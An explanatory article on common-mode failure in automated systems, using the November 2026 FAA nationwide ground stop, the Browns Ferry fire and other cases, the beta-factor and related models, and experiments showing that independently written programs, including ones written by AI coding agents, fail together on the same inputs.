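# Common-mode failure in militaries and economies dependent on automated systems

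## What is a common-mode failure?

A common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure, occurs when one cause makes several components of a system fail at about the same time. The idea comes from reliability engineering, the study of how and how often systems break down. It matters most in systems with spares, because a spare gives no protection against a cause that disables it along with the original. Economies and armed forces are increasingly exposed to such failures as they hand work over to automated systems that run the same software and exchange data over the same networks.

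A large example occurred in US air traffic control on Friday 13 November 2026. It began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a question-and-answer page from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system. The agency halted departures nationwide as a precaution and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that about 1,000 connection attempts were hitting the agency's telecommunications network every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle. Radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA named two possible sources of the connection attempts, a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris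 had been installing a new router. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and controllers brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked.

FlightAware, a flight-tracking service, counted 9,132 cancelled flights that day. Military & Aerospace Electronics prints that figure alongside a larger one, 12,462, for which it names no source. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the schedule. Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US* cites the analytics company Cirium for 26,284 departures planned that Friday, only about 11,000 of them after 4 p.m., so 12,462 cancellations would exceed the number of flights left to depart, unless the figure includes inbound flights or ones that airlines had already dropped. FlightAware's count is about 35 per cent of Cirium's schedule and seems more reliable, though it includes some cancellations that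 the ground stop did not cause.

### The terms

Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks to catch an early train. Only one is needed, so the second adds *redundancy*, which means having more components than a task needs so that it can still be done if some fail. The second clock gives its full benefit only if the two have *independence*, which means that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. For example, a flat battery in a travel clock does not affect whether a mains clock rings.

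If two alarm clocks both plug into the wall, a power cut silences both. The power cut is the *shared cause*, which is the defect, input, event, supplier or attack that makes the components fail together. Dependence on the mains is the *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several components to one cause. The distinction is useful because nobody can list every shared cause in advance, but the owner can see that both clocks depend on the mains before anything goes wrong. Replacing one of them with a wind-up clock adds *diversity*, the use of different designs for the same task so that they do not share weaknesses. Diversity removes some coupling factors but leaves others in place. For example, a sleeper who misreads the timetable will still set both clocks to the wrong hour.

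A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops the whole system, like the only bridge to an island. A *monoculture* is a population in which most members have the same design and so the same weaknesses. For example, one disease can kill every tree on a street planted only with elms.

A *cascade* is a sequence in which one component's failure overloads or disables the next. If one road closes at rush hour, its traffic jams the next road, whose drivers then jam a third. A cascade can look like a common-mode failure because both end with many components out of action. One way to tell them apart is to imagine protecting a single component. Widening the second road may stop the jam from spreading, because the third road was only in danger from the second. But giving one of the mains clocks a backup battery doesn't keep the other running, because the power cut affects each clock directly.

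### Testing the terms on the ground stop

For the 17 centres, this was a common-mode failure. They are in different parts of the country, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that one centre's trouble caused another's. The flood was the shared cause. The coupling factors were the network that all the centres use and its 25-year-old Cisco routers, which The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) describes as overwhelmed throughout the network. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) adds that controllers saw intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. This detail matters most for the definition because it shows that one cause at times degraded both.

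The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee a preliminary account of the network failure on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. An L3Harris technician had tried to install the new device at El Dorado on 21 October and given up. He had trouble again on 13 November, because the primary fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about and the device could not configure itself properly, but he forced the installation through. This flooded the old copper backup line with signalling, and the flood spread across the network. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that a multicast setting, which sends the same message to many receivers at once, was on by default and had no use at the site. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary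 to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the day after Bedford's account that the result was a "loop of data".

Bedford said that the flood "cascaded", but it is unclear from the testimony whether it was a cascade in the strict sense. It was if each overwhelmed router sent out further connection attempts, because one device's failure then helped to bring down the next. If the old routers merely dropped data under the load, one cause was hitting many devices. Even a cascade among routers can reach the centres as a single shared cause.

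El Dorado alone seems to have been enough to start the trouble, although it was not a single point of failure. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, according to Gulf News' *US flight shutdown*. An engineer checking which sites the network could lose would have correctly judged that it could run without El Dorado, but would have missed the harm that El Dorado's traffic could do. A search for single points of failure finds only components whose loss would stop the system, so it can miss those that do damage by what they send.

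The network was also developing a small monoculture of routers. After the ground stop, technicians switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers elsewhere in the network. These shared a model and a feature, which is a coupling factor, but they had not failed together. L3Harris had installed the same device at least 68 times before without trouble, and AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* recounts that Senator Maria Cantwell asked at the hearing why this installation was different. On Bedford's account, the difference was the faulty fibre line and the decision to continue despite it, so the feature was a weakness that needed a trigger. But a router in Amarillo, about three weeks old, also malfunctioned, and Bedford's account as reported by FedScoop does not cover that site. If the same thing went wrong at both sites, what one technician did in Arkansas cannot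 be the whole explanation.

In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. The old units came from Cisco and the new ones from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If L3Harris is right, mixing equipment can itself cause a failure, which weakens the case for diversity as the cure for monoculture. But Duffy and Cisco, in its postmortem, both say the two types can work together if someone integrates them properly, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise maintains that its device worked as the installer had configured it. All of them have a stake in the argument, including Duffy, who was asking Congress for $50 billion and who conceded that the FAA should have supervised the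 contractor better.

The accounts partly agree. Duffy called the equipment sound, and even L3Harris does not claim that either router would have failed by itself. The trouble arose where new equipment connected to old. In diversity as defined above, two different designs each do the whole job separately, so one can take over if the other fails. The Cisco and Juniper units instead had to work together, and every connection between unlike parts added a possible point of failure. The ground stop is evidence about half-finished upgrades, and it counts against diversity only where the diverse parts depend on each other.

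The official explanation may still change. The FAA was evaluating its root-cause analysis when Bedford spoke. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight of it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* also reports that Duffy said L3Harris had not turned over the network logs for the day, while the company said the FAA had had full access to them since 14 November.

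### Six outages in six days

The ground stop fell in a bad week. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists it with five others.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped working | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other 365 services, for nearly 24 hours | A software bug dating from July |
| 13 November | Workday | Services for more than 10,000 companies | An unintended link between the disaster-recovery system and the live databases |
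| 13 November | FAA | Reliable radar and radio links at 17 centres | Routers overloaded with data |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Final aircraft weights and other data that pilots need before departure | None specified |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customer logins and transfers | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services | An internal update |

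Kerravala concludes that none of the six outages was a cyberattack and that, as far as anyone can tell, none was related to another. His piece is a guest column that goes on to present a security vendor as a model, and it relies mostly on the organisations' own early statements about the causes, so it cannot settle the matter. Later reporting in Hindustan Times also describes the outages as unrelated. In the Workday case, the reported cause was a link between the live system and the disaster-recovery system meant to take over if it failed. That link would be a coupling factor between a system and its own backup, within one company.

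Six large outages in six days could be chance, depending on how common large outages are. Suppose they occur independently, at an average of two every six days. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events that arrive at a steady rate, then gives a probability of about 1.7 per cent for six or more in a particular six-day stretch. But a year has about sixty such stretches, and the chance that at least one of them has six or more outages is about 64 per cent. If the average is one outage every six days instead, that chance drops below 4 per cent. The average depends on which outages count as large. In a quieter week, United's delayed departures might not have been counted.

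Even a count that ruled out chance would not show what linked the failures. To establish the link, investigators need to find a component that the victims share, such as a supplier, a software version or an expired security certificate, and evidence that it failed before they did. If that component caused the failures, organisations without it should have kept running, and investigators need to explain why any that had it also kept running. The five en-route centres that stayed stable on 13 November are worth studying for the same reason. The most persuasive evidence comes from repair. A national network stabilised when L3Harris blocked two sites, which tied the scattered symptoms to one source far better than their timing had. No comparable repair links the six outages.

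The same test would work on a less famous coincidence. The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) reports that the US National Weather Service also had nationwide internet and communications trouble on the day of the ground stop, with no immediate sign of a connection. An investigator would check whether the two agencies shared any circuits, and whether the Weather Service's trouble eased when L3Harris cut off El Dorado and Amarillo.

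Some apparent clusters of outages are a single failure that shows up in several places. The JPMorgan outage also affected customers of other banks who were trying to exchange money with Chase, and they could easily have thought their own bank was down. Other clusters may have a weaker link. If many firms rush changes through before the late-November holidays, outages will cluster without any technical connection. The rush would then be a weak shared cause, which makes each failure more likely but not certain.

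### Copies of one design

Automation matters to common-mode failure because it replaces many different people with copies of one design, and networks then connect the copies. A hundred copies of a good program make fewer mistakes than a hundred clerks, but given the same input, they all make the same mistake together. The clerks make different mistakes on different days, and a colleague often catches them. People are not fully independent either, since they learn from the same manuals and believe the same rumours. But a faulty software update can introduce the same error into every machine that receives it in one afternoon, and it would be hard to give all the clerks the same bad habit that quickly.

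The FAA had been introducing an AI system that helps to identify problems and reroute aircraft, and on the day of the ground stop the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said that investigators would check for a link. Officials later said that they had no evidence of one, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The system runs from one location near Washington and, as Arab News notes, only sends recommendations to the control centres. Some of the controllers who receive a bad recommendation will therefore notice it before it takes effect. If the centres carried out the system's instructions automatically, the same bad instruction could take effect at all 22 of them at once.

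## How much does redundancy help when failures are dependent?

If two machines each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. A backup that is a copy of the same machine rarely gives that much protection, because some causes disable both. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which needs only two numbers, to estimate how much protection remains.

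### The beta-factor model

Let Q be the probability that a unit fails when someone needs it. Let β, the *beta factor*, be the fraction of its failures that come from causes which also disable its backups. The unit then fails by itself with probability (1−β)Q, and along with its backups with probability βQ. A pair fails if both units happen to break down separately or if a shared cause strikes, so its failure probability is about

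((1−β)Q)² + βQ

If each unit's probability of failure, Q, is 0.001 and the fraction of failures that are shared, β, is 0.05, the probability that both units fail is about 0.000051, compared with 0.000001 if failures were independent. The pair is about fifty times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests, even though 95 per cent of each unit's failures are unrelated to the other unit. The second unit is still worth having, since one unit alone would fail about twenty times as often as the pair.

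Adding a third unit changes the independent-failure term from a square to a cube but leaves the common-cause term, βQ, unchanged, so the total failure probability falls only to about 0.000050. If failures were independent, the third unit would make total failure a thousand times less likely. Halving β helps far more than adding a third unit, lowering the pair's failure probability to about 0.000026.

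If a single unit fails with probability Q, and a share β of those failures have a common cause that disables every copy, the group's failure probability never drops below βQ, however many copies the owner adds. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single unit by a factor of 1/β at most. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, which would limit the improvement to tenfold. He concludes that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little if each unit is already fairly reliable. A third unit helps more when units are less reliable, because separate breakdowns coincide more often. For units that fail one time in ten, with β at 0.05, it cuts the group's failure probability from about 1.4 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

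Since β is a fraction, it can also rise when equipment gets better. If the manufacturer in the first example eliminates half of the failures that affect only one unit, β rises from 0.05 to almost 0.1, but the pair fails about as often as before because the shared causes remain.

The model came out of nuclear safety analysis. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, traces it to work by Fleming in 1975. That year, a US government study of reactor safety known as WASH-1400 brought "common mode" failures into the risk assessment of nuclear plants. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the procedure behind the study's numbers for these failures "extremely weak".

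### Browns Ferry and Dallas

On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled safety systems and their backups. Workers had opened a sealed hole in a wall to run more cables through it. According to a 1975 bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they were resealing the hole and used a candle flame to check for air leaking through a temporary seal. The seal was highly combustible and caught fire.

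NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* puts the start of the fire at about 12:20 p.m. About 20 minutes later, an operator noticed controls and instruments behaving oddly. He shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered its cooling systems. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because its fuel keeps producing heat.

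The room where the fire started held power and control cables for both the safety systems and their backups. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for a second. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operators improvised by lowering the pressure in the reactor so that a condensate booster pump could supply enough water to cool the core.

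The fire was the shared cause, and the common cable route was the coupling factor. Extra emergency pumps with cables on the same route would have failed with the others, and years of successful pump tests would not have revealed the danger. Regulators had published guidance on the independence of safety circuits in February 1974, before the fire, according to an NRC brochure on the fire.

Concern about a different shared cause made the damage worse. Regulators had feared that water would short-circuit equipment and disable backup safety systems, so they encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers in electrical areas. The cable room had no fire hoses. NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) concludes that early use of water would have significantly shortened the fire and reduced the damage. Rules that the NRC adopted in 1980 addressed the coupling factor directly by requiring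 plant owners to show that a fire in any one room would leave at least one system able to cool the core, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* explains. Owners can check this without predicting how a fire will start.

On 19 September 2025, air traffic control in Dallas lost both the primary and secondary data paths serving the area's radars, radios and computer systems. The facility manages the airspace around Dallas-Fort Worth International and Dallas Love Field. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas* reports that American Airlines' chief operating officer, David Seymour, said the FAA had traced the problem to two cut fibre-optic cables. The resulting ground stop lasted about five hours, and American cancelled more than 530 flights that day. AVweb's *ATC Redundancy Problem in Dallas* reports that the airline released nine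 flights between 3 and 6 p.m., compared with a normal rate of about 100 an hour.

The FAA blamed repeated failures in a data service from the telecommunications company Frontier. It also blamed its contractor L3Harris for not making sure that the redundancy worked. It is unclear from these accounts whether the two cuts had one cause. If a single accident severed both cables, the paths must have run close together somewhere, and the outage was a common-mode failure like the one at Browns Ferry. But if one cable had broken earlier and nobody had repaired it, Dallas was already running without a backup, and the second cut was an ordinary single failure. The FAA also blamed outdated infrastructure, which is less persuasive as an explanation for the cuts themselves because new cables can be cut too.

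In June 2025, someone cut a fibre-optic line near Jacksonville, Florida, and controllers for much of the Southeast briefly lost radar. A backup kept them in contact with aircraft, and no flights were affected, according to WUSF's *Cut fiber line near Jacksonville briefly disrupts air traffic controllers around Southeast* (2025). In April, controllers handling Newark's traffic had lost radar and radio for 90 seconds because the backup line did not take over when the primary failed, an FAA official told a Senate panel (Bloomberg Government, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). A backup can therefore have a fault of its own, which the owner may discover only when the primary fails.

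### Estimating β from past failures

Analysts estimate β from failure records by counting how often one cause disabled more than one unit. Suppose a plant's paired pumps have had 100 failure events, 95 involving one pump and 5 involving both. That makes 105 individual pump failures, of which 10 came from shared causes, so β is about 0.095.

In a group of more than two, the beta-factor model is crude, because it treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group. The *alpha-factor model* allows for partial losses. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events in which exactly k units of the group failed:

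αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled k units and m is the size of the group. For the paired pumps, α₂ is 0.05, which is lower than β because α₂ counts events rather than pumps. A group of four has separate factors for losing two, three and four units, so an analyst can distinguish a cause that usually disables two units from one that disables all four.

Shock models also describe how partial losses occur. In Vesely's 1977 version, shocks such as power surges hit the group at random times, and each unit has the same chance of failing in each shock. If that chance is one half, a shock to four units disables two on average, and disables all four one time in sixteen. For a group of any size, the model needs only three numbers: how often units fail by themselves, how often shocks arrive, and how likely a shock is to disable a unit. Stott and colleagues point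 out that analysts cannot count shocks directly, because a shock that breaks nothing does not appear in the failure records.

The estimates depend heavily on what failed and why. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates alpha factors for equipment at US nuclear plants by starting with general estimates and adjusting them using the record for each type of equipment. In the general estimates, the factors for environmental causes such as heat, smoke and debris are two to three times the overall average, while those for faults inside a component are about half of it. Strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, are also at two to three times the average, while pumps and generators are well below it. This makes sense because debris in the water can reach every strainer at once, but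 a worn bearing affects only one pump.

Analysts must also judge from the records whether failures that happened close together had the same cause. The database does not show how often operators called on the equipment, so analysts infer it from test schedules, and the result depends on whether crews test all the components together or one at a time. Errors can make the estimated risk too high or too low. An NRC report warns that some modelling choices may exaggerate common-cause risk. A likely example, from Ma and colleagues, is applying estimates from within one reactor unit to equipment spread across neighbouring units, where the coupling is probably weaker.

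Ma and colleagues found that common-cause failures at US plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline leaves analysts with less evidence for the next estimate. β has not necessarily fallen, because it would stay the same if ordinary failures had declined just as quickly.

### Why hardware estimates do not suit software

Two pumps of the same model wear at different rates, so most of their failures happen separately. Software does not wear out, and a bug in a program is in every copy from the start. For such a bug, β depends mainly on how often the copies receive the triggering input at the same time, and it can be close to 1. Copies that read different sensors may not fail together. Pump failure histories cannot be used to estimate β for these bugs.

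Adding copies can also spread the problem across barriers that should contain it. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes how duplicated modules in a nuclear control system can fail together within one unit, between units, and across divisions, the separate channels that back each other up. Using different programs reduces this risk but may not remove it, because some inputs may be hard for every programmer. Researchers describe this pattern with a *difficulty function*, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on each input.

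Nuclear engineers have no agreed way to quantify software failure, according to Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. One industry method is to assume, without estimating its probability, that a software failure has disabled the whole system, and then calculate how much the risk to the plant rises. Bao and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. In their case study, software common-cause failures were improbable, and the digital design made damage to the reactor core less likely than the old analogue design did. They may be right about that design, but they were demonstrating a tool they had built, and their probabilities are hard to check without an agreed method. US regulators still expect an analysis of diversity for the systems that shut reactors down.

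One digital controller may operate several pumps and valves that do different jobs, and its failure stops all of them. Ma and colleagues point out that this does not fit the traditional definition of a common-cause failure, since the pumps and valves are not backups for one another. They recommend that the risk model explicitly include the dependence on the controller, which an average taken from past pump failures would miss.

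### From a pair to a fleet

An armed force or a delivery company may run a thousand identical machines and need only most of them to work, so the number that fail together matters more than whether a particular pair does. Let N be the number of machines, p the probability that each fails during an operation, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the failures of any two machines, which is 0 if the machines fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

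The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the correlation. The spread around it is different. Score each unit 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. Each score has a variance of p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). The variance of the number of failures is therefore

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this variance. The results below are for 1,000 units that each fail one time in a hundred.

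| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The last column gives the size of an independent fleet whose proportion of failed units would vary by the same amount. With a correlation of only 0.1, a fleet of 1,000 is as unpredictable as about 10 independent machines. Buying more does not help much, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. This limit is similar to the limit of 1/β for a group of backups, and ρ and β are closely related. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, the correlation between the two units' failures is also about 0.05.

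Average reliability does not show whether failures are dependent. One fleet of 1,000 units might lose about 10 in every operation, while another has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000 in each operation and otherwise loses none. Both average 99 per cent reliability. The first owner can keep 20 spares and will almost always have enough. Spares of the same design don't help the second owner, because they fail with the rest. An inspector who watches 50 operations has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures in the second fleet, so it may look better than the first for a long time.

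Which fleet is better depends on the task. If the operation needs 900 working units, the first fleet will practically always succeed, while the second will fail completely one time in a hundred. If it needs all 1,000, the first fleet will almost never succeed, while the second will succeed 99 times in a hundred. Dependence between failures is therefore harmful when the plan relies on some units surviving the loss of others, as any plan based on redundancy does.

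Two fleets with the same average loss and the same correlation between failures can have very different chances of total loss. A fleet of 1,000 units with a correlation of 0.1 might lose about 109 units in one operation out of eleven and none in the others. Or it might lose about 9 units in a typical operation and the entire fleet about once in a thousand operations. Both patterns have an average loss of 10 units and a standard deviation of about 32. A short record is unlikely to include the total loss, so the owner has to look for its possible causes in the coupling factors, which are the things all 1,000 units have in common.

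## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Copies of one program share every bug in it. *N-version programming* is meant to avoid this by having several teams write separate versions of the program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If one of three versions mishandles a special case, the other two outvote it, provided they don't fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a thousand inputs and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three fails about three times in a million.

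*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such a mistake would be in every version, however many teams wrote them.

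### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by teams who never speak to each other can still fail together. Their proof considers the population of programs that teams might write from one specification and uses a difficulty function, θ(x), which is the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. They treat two teams working in isolation as two random draws from this population.

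For any particular input x, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. The overall probability of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ(x)² across all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the weighted average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. E[θ] is the probability that a single program fails, so E[θ]² is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In practically any real task some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one,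 so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails with probability 0.0005. Two versions both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in four million. Joint failure is therefore 1,000 times more likely than it would be under independence, even though the teams had no contact. When one version fails, a second also fails half the time, which corresponds to a beta factor of 0.5.

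Voting does not help in this example, because each version has an even chance of being wrong on a hard input, and so does a majority vote of 3, 5 or 99 versions. If more than half of all versions fail on a hard input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If fewer than half fail, adding versions helps, but often slowly. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population whose versions fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than a tenth of them to fail. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

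The theorem is about averages, so a particular pair of programs may do better, and will never fail together if the two fail on different inputs. But this is hard to show. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for a new specification would take many independently written programs, so the theorem gives a reason to distrust independence but no number to use instead. Testing the finished system is slow. By their calculation, 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. The standard in civil aviation is closer to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels.

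### Two methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

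P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for method B. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than two independent programs would.

Suppose that method B, like method A, has 0.1 per cent of inputs that defeat half of its versions. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, no input can defeat both programs. If one in a thousand of the hard inputs is common to both methods, the programs fail together as often as independence predicts. If half of them are, joint failure is 500 times as likely as independence predicts. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice, though they add that requiring different methods can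 do no worse than Eckhardt and Lee's result. The amount of overlap depends largely on why the inputs are hard. Using a different programming language may remove errors that the old one invited, but it won't correct a programmer's misunderstanding of geometry.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a direct test. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions on them, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

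Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested reference program. The inputs represented unusual events, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

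Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 127 inputs on which two or more failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Teaching at a shared university cannot explain it either, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

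Some of the mistakes are understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line and considered only one of the two ways this can happen. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits the idea of a difficulty function.

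Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 702 inputs on average, while the published counts imply that a majority vote of three programs failed on about 37, averaged over every possible group of three. If the programs had failed independently, that average would have been about 1. However, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues.

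The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors. He and his former students complained that the programming was casual, the tests were too few and the task was too small to allow much diversity. They cited a UCLA study of six versions in six languages, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

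In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does little to show whether programs fail independently. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger statistical argument, and a NASA-led study of 20 programs later reached the same conclusion. The complaint that their experiment was unrealistic is stronger, but it also applies to the UCLA study, whose programmers were students too.

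Another objection was that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but the objection deserved more credit because some systems can stop safely. Their own 1986 paper describes railway signals around Gothenburg that turn red whenever two programs disagree.

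### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little help, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

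| | Students, Knight and Leveson | AI agents, Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

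The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but this may not mean agents are better programmers. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, and that agents got no chance to fix programs that failed the 200 tests. The specification has also been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

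Comparing the 429 observed coincident failures with the 115 expected under independence understates how dependent the failures were. The worst program failed so often that its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30. The observed number would still be at least 419, because the Rust programs alone had that many, as did the Pascal programs, and removing one program leaves at least one of those groups complete.

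Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) are nearly in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5,0) contains all of them, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

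Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is unconvincing for the circle mistake, because whether three points fit in a circle is not ambiguous, and they treat the mistake as a programming error in their own analysis of the code. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles very close to a threshold, which caused errors in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clearer wording would resolve the ambiguity about angles, but it might not correct a misconception that many programmers share.

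Using a different agent system or programming language made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of those from different systems. More than half of the pairs written in different languages also failed on exactly the same inputs, so in Littlewood and Miller's terms, different systems and languages hardly counted as different methods.

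Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming with agents useful, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 had no majority failures, so the other 5,452 produced every failure that remained. An average of 130.99 over 17,296 groups makes about 2.27 million failures, or about 416 for each of the 5,452. The worst group had 419, so nearly every group that failed at all failed about equally often. Unrelated faults would be very unlikely to produce such similar counts, which means that voting removed the individual faults and left the shared one.

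The totals fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A program chosen at random would then have a 37.5 per cent chance of containing the shared fault. In a group of three, the chance that at least two contain it would be 31 per cent, so voting in threes would give very little protection against it.

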